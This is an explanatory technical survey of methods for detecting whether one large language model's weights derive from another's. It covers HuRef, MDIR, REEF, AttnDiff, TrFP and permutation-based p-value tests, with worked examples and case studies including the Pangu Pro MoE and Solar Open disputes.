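Zeng and colleagues' method, HuRef, compares products of weight matrices in which the rearrangements cancel out. The attention calculation uses a matrix Q to produce the queries and a matrix K to produce the keys, but it depends on them only through the product QKᵀ, where the T means that rows and columns are swapped. Each entry of QKᵀ comes from multiplying a row of Q by a row of K. In the example below, a slash separates the rows, and the disguise is a quarter turn, which changes each row (a, b) into (−b, a).

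| Matrix | Original model | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 1, 2 / 0, 1 | −2, 1 / −1, 0 |
| K | 2, 1 / 1, 3 | −1, 2 / −3, 1 |
| QKᵀ | 4, 7 / 1, 3 | 4, 7 / 1, 3 |

The top-left entry of the product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 in the original and (−2)×(−1) + 1×2 = 4 in the copy. The cosine similarity between the two versions of Q is 0, as it is for K, so comparing Q and K directly would suggest that the models were unrelated, while comparing the products reveals that they are related.

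The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix C, not only for rotations. If the copier replaces Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, the product becomes QC·C⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. Many current models encode each token's position in the queries and keys before multiplying them, which rules out most such disguises for Q and K, but not for the other two attention matrices, V and O.

Reordering the coordinates of the whole model would still change QKᵀ, so HuRef multiplies it on both sides by X, a table of the numbers with which the model represents some chosen tokens. If P is the reordering, the disguised copy gives

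(XP)(P⁻¹QC)(C⁻¹KᵀP)(P⁻¹Xᵀ) = XQKᵀXᵀ

and every P and C disappears. HuRef uses two more products of this kind, XVOXᵀ for the rest of the attention layer and XW₁W₂Xᵀ for the two feed-forward matrices.

The choice of tokens for X matters because developers often add new tokens to a model's vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues tokenize a large standard body of text and discard tokens that never occur in it, which removes most of the added ones. From the rest, they keep a fixed number of the rarest tokens, since later training seldom changes these. Because the number of tokens is fixed, the three products have the same size for every model. In their experiments, comparing the products in the last two layers was enough.

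HuRef is slightly less precise than the plain cosine but more resistant to disguise. The ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 0.9135 and 0.9995 on these products. The two models with continued training in Chinese scored lowest, though both had scored above 0.995 on the plain cosine. No unrelated model scored above 0.032, so the gap between related and unrelated models is still very wide.

A company that keeps its weights secret can't publish these matrix products without revealing something about the weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore convert the products into a picture, using an encoder that maps similar products to similar inputs for an image generator. LLaMA and its descendants then have similar pictures. The owner also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the picture came from the products without revealing them. The scheme depends on owners taking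 part, which someone hiding a copy has little reason to do.

### Subtracting what all models have in common

Thakur and Khoury also multiply matrices to cancel out rearrangements, but they don't need the token table. Each block in a transformer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, so the result must use the same coordinates as the input. If W_in is the first matrix of a feed-forward block and W_out the last, the product M = W_out·W_in has its input and output in the model's coordinates, and reordering the hidden units in between doesn't change M.

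These products have a feature in common even when the models are unrelated. Training tends to give the entries on the diagonal of M a shared average, usually a negative one. Thakur and Khoury found that a test based on this feature alone had an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. They therefore remove it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's d diagonal entries, and I is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its diagonal entries average −2, and R has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The method then computes the cosine similarity between the R of each block in one model and the R of each block in the other. It finds the one-to-one pairing of blocks with the highest total similarity and averages the similarities of the pairs.

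Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with Code Llama. Thakur and Khoury also compared it with seven separately trained models of the same architecture. They write that all seven scored below 0.00005, but their table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. Code Llama's score is more than 800 times even that higher figure. But with only seven controls, the p-value can't be lower than one in eight.

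In tests on language models with about 30 million weights, students distilled from a teacher had an average similarity score of 0.002, about the same as unrelated models, while copies with up to 70% of their weights pruned scored at least 0.855. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect the score, but deliberate training can. In one experiment on small networks, an attacker lowered the score to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, and getting reliably below it reduced performance by 12%.

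The method only works if both models have the same number of layers and the same number of coordinates. That excludes many pruned models.

### Working out how one model maps onto another

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents MDIR, a method meant to recover the rearrangement that HuRef cancels.

The comparison starts with the embeddings, the table that holds a row of numbers for every token. Two models with different tokenizers still share many tokens, such as "take" and "-tion", so the investigator can compare their rows for those tokens. If the second model is a rearranged copy of the first, some rotation will bring the first model's rows close to the second's.

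MDIR uses the polar decomposition to find the rotation that best maps E′ onto E. The decomposition splits the product E′ᵀE into one factor that rotates (and perhaps reflects) and another that only stretches, and MDIR keeps the rotation, U. For an ordinary fine-tune, U is close to the identity matrix. If someone has reordered the coordinates, U has one value near 1 in each row and column, and the positions of these values show which coordinate went where. For unrelated models, U looks like a random rotation, with small values throughout.

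MDIR next looks for the reordering that best agrees with U and adds up the entries of U that it picks out. This sum, c, can't exceed the number of coordinates, n. The bound on the p-value is

p ≤ n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n!, the number of possible orders, compensates for having chosen the best one. In a model with 896 coordinates, c has to exceed about 102 before the bound drops below 1. Beyond that, the bound falls extremely fast, and MDIR routinely produces p-values with thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Taking these values literally would be unwise, because the proof treats one embedding table as purely random numbers, which isn't true of a trained table.

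Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched clearly even when their data differed, but models that shared only their data showed no significant match.

MDIR also worked after a change of tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave it a new tokenizer and an embedding table of zeros, and continued training. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, too low to count as a detection. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, and MDIR matched 828 of the 896 coordinates correctly. By 4.82 billion, it matched them all. MDIR probably recovered the match because the inherited layers still took inputs in the old coordinates, so training fitted the new embeddings to those coordinates.

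Adding random noise to the embeddings doesn't hide a copy either, since noise large enough to do so would ruin the model. With noise as large as the embeddings, Llama-3.2-3B's score on the MMLU exam fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to chance, while c remained at 99.2% of its maximum.

Once the embeddings match, the investigator can apply the same procedure to individual layers. Comparing layers this way showed that the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B came from layers 0 to 5, every third layer from 8 to 29, and layers 30 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. It also showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's developers had said.

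A copier could still defeat the first step by rotating the coordinates by arbitrary angles instead of reordering them. U then wouldn't resemble any reordering, and the investigator would have to check the other matrices before ruling out descent. Like most similarity measures, MDIR can't show which of two related models came first. It also can't show which of several relatives is the closest.

### Traces of the random start

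MDIR's match between models with the same random starting weights fits Zhang and Goldstein's argument that training leaves a model's coordinates roughly where they started. They argue that rotating the coordinates doesn't change the model's answers, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the random start, which is determined by a number called the seed, as a fingerprint.

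Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, explain where this fingerprint comes from. They fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and recorded which token it ranked first for each. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to rank first, each would do so for 0.002% of sequences. With random seed 42, the same token ranked first for 3.95% to 6.35% of sequences, depending on their length. With seed 43, a different token ranked first for 5.20% to 10.20%. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of sequences.

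The bias arises because the function f in a feed-forward block lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. Its outputs therefore have a positive average whatever the input, and the random weights that follow turn this average into a fixed direction. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over many tokens, which cancels their differences and leaves what they share. In a simplified model, the outputs for different random inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 after one feed-forward block and 0.98 after an averaging step over 128 tokens.

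A little of this bias survives training. Li and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of web text, then compared its outputs on random inputs with those of its untrained version. The correlation was slightly higher than for a model from another seed, but the two ranges overlapped, so a single correlation is weak evidence.

The SeedPrints test runs both models on the same random inputs and finds the output positions that have the highest average values in both. For each of these positions, it measures whether the inputs that produce high values in one model also do so in the other. It then tests whether these correlations are, as a group, higher than unrelated models would produce. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

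SeedPrints runs the models rather than comparing their weights directly, and according to Zhang and Goldstein it can't compare models with different tokenizers. Its main advantage is separating models that differ only in their random seed. In the version published in 2026, Tong and colleagues warn that most methods have been tested on fine-tuned models, where recognising descent is considerably easier.

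Two teams that use the same code, architecture and random seed could start with identical weights and then train separately. MDIR counts the resulting models as related, even though neither team copied the other's trained weights.

### One number per matrix: Pangu Pro MoE

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, propose a much simpler fingerprint. In each layer, they compute the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices (Q, K, V and O), which measures how widely the weights are spread. This gives four sequences, one for each type of matrix, with one number per layer. They shift and rescale each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compute its correlation with the matching sequence from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequences by filling in values between the existing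 ones.

Reordering a matrix doesn't change the standard deviation of its weights, and rotating it hardly does. A fingerprint made of these standard deviations, layer by layer, also works on models of different sizes. But it is easy to falsify, because a copier can multiply Q by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next, and divide K by the same numbers. This leaves the products QKᵀ unchanged but distorts the sequences of standard deviations for both Q and K.

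In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", used this fingerprint to accuse Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts and Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, so they proposed that Huawei had enlarged Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei denied this, saying the model was not based on further training of another company's model.

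Yoon and colleagues checked their fingerprint on several known derivatives. The curves for Llama-3.1-70B and NVIDIA's fine-tune of it were nearly identical, as were those for Qwen2.5-7B and two of its fine-tunes. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture of experts that Alibaba openly made by enlarging a dense model. Its curves were also close to those of the dense model. For Pangu Pro MoE, the feed-forward matrices showed a match similar to that of the attention matrices.

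These checks show that derived models match, but they don't show that unrelated models rarely match, which is necessary to support an accusation. Models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, not far below 0.927, and twelve models provide too few unrelated pairs to estimate how often a score that high occurs by chance.

Sequences of this kind can also correlate strongly just because the spread of the weights tends to rise with depth in both models. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. Yoon and colleagues say that the patterns reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history. Two teams that chose similar architectures and training settings might therefore get similar curves independently.

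The amount of training also makes the match hard to interpret. According to Huawei's documentation, Pangu Pro MoE was trained on 13 trillion tokens. That is 26 times as many as in Code Llama's further training, which moved its weights far from Llama 2's. Yoon and colleagues take the match as proof that their fingerprint is durable. But the similarity could equally have some other cause, or, as they also suggest, Huawei's account of the training could be wrong.

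The correlations justify a closer look at Pangu Pro MoE, but they don't support the paper's further accusation that Huawei fabricated its technical report. Comparing individual weights would be a stronger test than comparing their spread. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in their comparison of 25 models, and their February 2026 revision still lists it as a model "of unclear origin".

### A shared mean: Solar Open

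In January 2026 the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Upstage, another Korean company, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the weights of the two models' normalisation layers. Unlike most weights in a model, these are nearly all positive, which makes a high cosine similarity almost inevitable.

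Take two lists of three weights, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is

3.00 / √(3.02 × 3.06) = 0.987

Both lists have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The products of the matching numbers are −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which add up to 0, so the mean-centred cosine similarity, or Pearson correlation, is 0. The lists looked alike only because all their numbers were close to 1. Even two unrelated lists of weights that typically vary by 23% around their mean would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 if the means weren't subtracted.

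Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* acknowledges this problem and withdraws the earlier conclusion. It adds two comparisons the original claim needed: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either model.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the best layer | 0.01 |
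| Solar Open and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Solar Open and GLM, 0.95 is the average similarity over all matched layers, while 0.99 is the similarity at layer 27, where it is highest. The 0.99 for Phi also comes from the layer with the highest similarity, so on a like-for-like comparison Phi resembles both models as much as they resemble each other. Sionic AI reports a standard deviation of 0.0012 across the matched layers, but a single layer at 0.99 would alone raise it to about 0.006. At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong or cover only some of the layers. This inconsistency doesn't affect the centred results.

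Each of these layers has 4,096 weights, and two unrelated lists of that length typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance. Solar Open's 0.01 is well within that range. In a derived model, layer 10 should resemble the parent's layer 10 far more than the parent's layer 30. But matched layers had an average correlation of 0.013, about the same as the 0.011 for mismatched layers.

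Sionic AI checked whether INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the normalisation weights during fine-tuning. Frozen weights would match the base model's automatically, which would make INTELLECT-3 a poor comparison. Sionic AI found that more than 90% of these weights had changed in the first three layers, and fewer than 10% from layer 13 onwards. The changes were small enough to leave the correlation at about 1.0.

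The revised analysis removes the evidence for copying but doesn't prove that Solar Open is independent. The normalisation weights it examines make up about one in 500,000 of the model's weights, and a determined copier could replace them. Sionic AI concludes that these weights can't show whether Solar Open was copied, and recommends methods such as HuRef.

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 20 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer. According to the report, Upstage kept the arrangement of experts close to the "proven designs" of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 8 of 128 experts active for each token plus one that is always on. Some resemblance in architecture is therefore expected and doesn't show whether Upstage copied any weights. Upstage also held a public verification session in January 2026, where it presented checkpoints and logs from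 the training run. Such records can provide evidence about whether the training began from random weights, which a comparison of two finished models can't.

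## Comparing activations, attention and gradients

Comparing weights requires knowing which weights in the two models correspond, and pruning can make that impossible. Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, a pruned and further trained version of Llama-2-7B, represents each token with 2,048 numbers instead of 4,096. Tang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.29 between these two models even when they compared HuRef's matrix products, which don't change when weights are rearranged.

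Alternatively, an investigator can run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers that each model computes partway through. The seventh number in one model needn't represent the same thing as the seventh in the other, so she can't match them directly. But she can compare which texts each model represents similarly.

### REEF and centred kernel alignment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, turned this idea into a fingerprint with four steps:

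1. Choose the inputs. They used 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.
2. Run both models and record the activations in layer 18 at the last token, which can draw on the whole text. This gives a table X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per text. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. Multiply each table by its own transpose, giving K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry measures how similarly a model represents two of the texts. K and L both have 200 rows and 200 columns, even if the models differ in width.
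4. Compute the centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the two models:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity again, applied to K and L instead of the weights. In the example below, three texts go through model A, a disguised copy of A, and an unrelated model B that uses only one number per text. The disguise is a quarter turn followed by doubling. Every column already averages zero.

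| | Model A | Disguised copy | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 |
| Text 2 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 | 1 |
| Text 3 | −1, −1 | 2, −2 | −1 |
| Similarity table | 4, −2, −2 / −2, 2, 0 / −2, 0, 2 | 16, −8, −8 / −8, 8, 0 / −8, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0 / 0, 1, −1 / 0, −1, 1 |

Every entry in the copy's similarity table is four times the matching entry in A's, so the CKA between A and the copy is 1. For A and B, the products of matching entries add up to 4 and the squares add up to 40 and 4, so the CKA is 4/√(40 × 4), or about 0.32.

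The same holds for any rotation or reordering R of the coordinates, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix:

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Multiplying all the activations by c multiplies K by c², which cancels in the fraction, but stretching some coordinates more than others changes the score.

In the original tests, models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.997 with it at layer 18, while unrelated models averaged 0.222. Llemma scored 0.996 despite very long further training. Six pruned versions scored between 0.93 and 1.00, and a merged model scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with its three parents.

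Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. It reports that directly comparing weights fails after 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, because WizardMath's weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with Llama-2-7B's. Two later papers measured 0.9965 and 0.9996 for the same pair. The paper's REEF scores for FuseChat, which learned from the predictions of several larger models, also match its scores for three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

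### Why unrelated models look alike

Tang and colleagues computed the CKA of two tables of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The tables had nothing in common, yet the score was 0.976.

This happens because of the diagonals of K and L, which hold each row's product with itself. For random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, that product is about 8,192, while the product of two different rows is typically about 90, positive or negative. Nearly the same large diagonal therefore dominates both similarity tables. With n texts and d numbers per text, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected formula that removes the diagonals gave 0.001.

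Real activations are far from random, so the correction matters less for them. Among seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, it lowered the average similarity of unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to the 0.65 given earlier. Qwen3-1.7B still resembled the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) more than its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

To find the source of the remaining resemblance, Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of the seven base models with random ones. The average corrected score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for a good part of the resemblance. They suggest that models trained on similar data for similar tasks represent texts similarly. Another possible cause, according to Shao and colleagues, is that giving every model the same inputs makes their activations alike. This could help explain why even the untrained models scored well above zero.

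In a larger test, all 672 unrelated pairs scored above REEF's usual threshold of 0.5, so REEF would wrongly flag them all as related. They averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.24 over all layers in the original paper. The two tests used different models, and differences in preparing the activations may also have contributed to the gap. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and describes this as REEF's convention, although REEF's published formula doesn't include it.

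Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, also found that REEF barely distinguished a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B from an unrelated Qwen model. They blamed the models' file format, safetensors, but that is unlikely to be the cause because a file format only determines how the weights are stored. A better explanation is that even unrelated models tend to resemble each other.

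REEF's scores are more useful for ranking candidates than for applying a fixed threshold. *Beyond QA Matching* tested REEF on 22 suspect models, with other members of the same family among the candidates. REEF ranked the correct parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. An investigator could use REEF to draw up a shortlist, then compare weights where possible.

### AttnDiff: how attention changes

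AttnDiff, the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, measures how a model's attention changes when one word in a prompt changes. It uses 60 pairs of prompts on six subjects, including code, medicine and safety. In one pair, "never" is changed to "always" in a statement that parallel lines never intersect.

Each attention head in a model produces a table of how much every token draws on the tokens before it. AttnDiff subtracts the original prompt's table from the edited prompt's table and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of its main patterns. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt pair yields 3,072 numbers. AttnDiff puts these numbers in a new table with one row per pair, then compares two models' tables using CKA. The procedure takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

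The subtraction removes attention patterns that depend on the prompt but not on the changed word. It raised Llemma's similarity to Llama-2-7B from 0.29 to 0.99 and lowered the average for eight unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16.

AttnDiff's scores stayed high after most modifications in its developers' tests. Pruned versions of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.988, and a merged model scored between 0.956 and 1.000 against each of its three parents. Models compressed with GPTQ, a common quantization method, scored between 0.945 and 1.000.

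The paper also tested AttnDiff on 36 related and 33 unrelated models. Its AUC was 0.988, hardly better than REEF's 0.987. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught every related model but, judging by the reported precision, also flagged eight unrelated ones. At 0.9, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight related ones. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's individual scores, which are above 0.98 for the derivatives of Llama-2-7B and below 0.23 for the listed unrelated models.

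AttnDiff did much worse on unrelated models when Tang and colleagues tested it. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and only 28.6% fell below 0.5. AttnDiff uses the uncorrected CKA with only 60 rows, so the large diagonals may be inflating its scores. Consistent with this, its developers had found that unrelated models scored high with 15 or fewer prompt pairs. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, since related pairs averaged 0.988.

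### TrFP: following the computation through the layers

Tang and colleagues propose a method of their own, TrFP, which tracks how much each layer changes the activations. If h₀ is the list of activations before the first layer and hₗ the list after layer l, TrFP computes three numbers for every layer and text:

- the relative size of the layer's change, ρₗ = ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖
- the difference between this and the previous layer's value, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
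- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ − h₀‖

Suppose a text's activations start at (3, 4), move to (6, 8) in the first layer and to (6, 5) in the second. The first layer's input and change both have length 5, so ρ₁ is 1. The second layer's input has length 10 and its change has length 3, so ρ₂ is 0.3. The three numbers for the second layer are 0.3, −0.7 and √10, or about 3.16. Rotating or reordering the coordinates doesn't alter them, because they depend only on lengths.

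TrFP does this for 200 texts. At each layer, it subtracts the average over all the texts, so that only differences between texts count, and rescales the three numbers to comparable sizes. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' numbers for each text and layer, and averages the results. If one model has more layers, TrFP pairs layers at the same relative depth.

The table shows how the three methods performed in tests by TrFP's developers. The related and unrelated pairs come from seven model families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and six other variants.

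| Models compared | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llemma | 0.998 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B and six pruned versions | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| 98 related pairs, average | 0.889 | 0.988 | 0.887 |
| 672 unrelated pairs, average | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.248 |
| Share of unrelated pairs below 0.5 | 0% | 28.6% | 100% |

TrFP also had no misses at a threshold of 0.5. Its average score was 0.88 for three models compressed with GPTQ and 0.81 for a merged model compared with its parents.

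A perfect result on 672 unrelated pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models come from only seven families, which can form only 21 different pairings, and variants of the same model tend to behave alike. These results include no independent test of TrFP, and other researchers got far more false alarms from both REEF and AttnDiff than their developers did.

TrFP also gave the quantized models lower scores than the heavily retrained Llemma, even though quantization only rounds the weights. The quantized models came from Falcon, OLMo and Qwen, while Llemma came from Llama 2, so TrFP's scores may depend heavily on the model family. If so, a threshold that works for one family might fail for another.

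Someone who knows the test texts can train a copy to evade TrFP. Tang and colleagues trained a copy against 200 texts, and its score on those texts fell almost to −1. On 200 other texts, which the training hadn't used, the score stayed above 0.5. In a similar test of AttnDiff by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, training against 12 known prompt pairs lowered the score on those pairs to 0.738, but the score on new pairs remained at 0.991. An investigator should therefore keep the test texts secret until she has the suspect model's weights.

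### TensorGuard: gradients

A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change some chosen result. TensorGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, feeds random noise x into a weight matrix, takes the length of the output o as the result, and computes the gradient

G = xᵀ (o / ‖o‖)

TensorGuard summarises the gradients of many matrices in 14 statistics, such as their mean and standard deviation, and adds the model's parameter count and number of layers. In a test with eight base models, it assigned 47 of 50 derived models to the right one.

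Much of this success may come from recognising architectures rather than descent. Since o / ‖o‖ always has length 1, the size of G equals the length of x, whatever the weights are. Given that size, the matrix's shape almost entirely determines the standard deviation of its entries. Four of the 14 statistics are sizes and four are standard deviations, so with the parameter and layer counts, ten of the 16 numbers mainly describe the architecture. The fingerprint would probably be poor at distinguishing Open LLaMA from Llama 2, which share an architecture but no weights. Shao and colleagues tested an improved version, which had an AUC of 0.798 and detected only 37% of derived models at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

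## Tests whose false-alarm rate is known

Most of the methods described so far need control models to show how high unrelated models score, and the results can vary greatly with the choice of controls. Two tests from Stanford University need no control models because they use random choices from the original training run, which a team training its own model would not know. If a suspect model reflects those choices, the investigator can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a match.

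Two companies can train the same architecture on the same text and get models that behave alike, but the random details of one training run shouldn't turn up in the other. Similarly, two packs of cards shuffled separately will almost never end up in the same order.

Zhu and colleagues use the order of a model's hidden units. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which the model saw its training examples.

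### The order of the hidden units

Shuffling a model's hidden units doesn't change its answers, which helps a copier disguise it but also makes a test possible. The order of the units in a finished model depends only on the random starting weights, since nothing in ordinary training favours unit 1 over unit 7,000. The training run could just as easily have produced the same model with its units in any other order. An investigator can therefore make her own comparison models by shuffling the original's hidden units, in four steps:

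1. Measure the similarity between the original and the suspect, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Make 99 copies of the original, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Measure the similarity between the suspect and each copy.
4. Rank the 100 results. The p-value is the original's place divided by 100.

If the suspect is unrelated, the original is no more likely to come first than any of its shuffled copies, so first place gives a p-value of 0.01.

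Suppose the original has three hidden units with weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and the suspect has 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. The squared differences add up to 0.03, compared with between 0.73 and 3.41 for the other five orders of the original's units. The true order gives the smallest sum of the six, so the p-value is 1/6. A real block has thousands of units and far too many orders to try, so the investigator takes a random sample of them.

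The calculation assumes that the original model's random starting weights were chosen by a method that treats every hidden unit alike, and that the training procedure did the same. Standard methods meet this condition. A procedure that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would not. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, needs a slightly different proof, but the result still holds.

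The proof assumes nothing about the suspect model or either model's training data, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's claims about it. A poor similarity measure makes the test miss more derived models but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had dismissed the distance between weights as unreliable because some related pairs of models were further apart than unrelated ones. Ranking the distance against shuffled copies probably solves this by giving each pair its own scale.

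### Very small p-values without the copies

A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for someone screening hundreds of models, and reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid making copies by using a similarity measure whose behaviour they can calculate in advance.

They pair each hidden unit in the original with one in the suspect, looking for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. In a derived model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an unrelated model, the pairing is just a random order. The Spearman rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the natural order:

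ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places unit i is out of position. A perfect match gives ρ = 1, and random pairings average 0. Since every order is equally likely for an unrelated model, a standard formula converts ρ into a p-value that is approximate but very close for thousands of units. In a Llama-2-7B block, which has 11,008 hidden units, a correlation of 0.1 has a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

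Shuffling the units in one block doesn't affect any other block, so each block provides separate evidence. Fisher's method combines the blocks' p-values by multiplying them and calculating how often chance would produce a product that small. For example, two blocks that each have a p-value of 0.05 have a combined p-value of about 0.017.

### The Llama family and Miqu-70B

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of these pairs, 69 share a base model and 141 don't. The test detected all 69 related pairs. With the matching method, each had a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could handle. A p-value that small remains convincing even after screening millions of models. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

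Llemma was among the models detected, despite its 750 billion tokens of further training. Comparing outputs would have been much less reliable, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the separately trained LLaMA-7B did.

The test also showed that Miqu-70B shares an origin with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Miqu-70B is a leaked model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. The two models have the same architecture, and comparing them gave a p-value no higher than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models with that architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2. Because the test is symmetric, it can't show which model came from the other. The conclusion that Miqu-70B came from Llama 2 depends on other facts, such as which model existed first.

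A low p-value could mean that one model was derived from the other, that both were fine-tuned from the same base or, as with MDIR, that they were trained separately from the same starting weights.

### Disguised and resized models

The exact test only works on models with the same number of hidden units, and a copier can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the effect of shuffling with a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B that gives the same outputs as the original. The test gave a p-value of 0.52 when comparing the two.

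Their sturdier test uses a feature of most current models. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights, and the block multiplies their two results together:

output = D(f(Gx) × Ux)

G and U are the gate and up matrices, x is the input, f is a simple function and D combines the hidden units. A copier who moves a hidden unit has to move its row in both G and U, or the block will multiply the wrong numbers together. The investigator runs text through both models and pairs their hidden units twice, once using the gate results and once using the up results. She then measures the rank correlation between the two pairings.

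Suppose the original's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 have become units 3, 1, 4 and 2 in a disguised copy. This order has a correlation of 0 with the natural order, so the exact test does not detect the copy. But the gate and up results both give the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation between the two pairings is 1.

Zhu and colleagues couldn't prove that the resulting number is a true p-value, because the gate and up pairings in unrelated models might agree for some reason other than descent. The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, while those for all 69 related pairs were at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The even spread supports the test at ordinary thresholds such as 0.01, but 141 pairs are far too few to show that a value of 10⁻¹⁰ means a one-in-ten-billion chance of a false alarm.

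Zhu and colleagues ran a harder check on two 7-billion-parameter models that had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, using the sturdier test and three versions of the exact one. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93. One value of 0.03 among 16 is unremarkable, so similar training alone didn't cause false alarms.

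The sturdier test also identified a disguised copy that HuRef could not. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama-2-7B's coordinates, replaced its normalisation weights and adjusted the other weights to compensate. The similarities between the disguised and original models on HuRef's three matrix products were then 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, no higher than those of some separately trained models. The sturdier test gave a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

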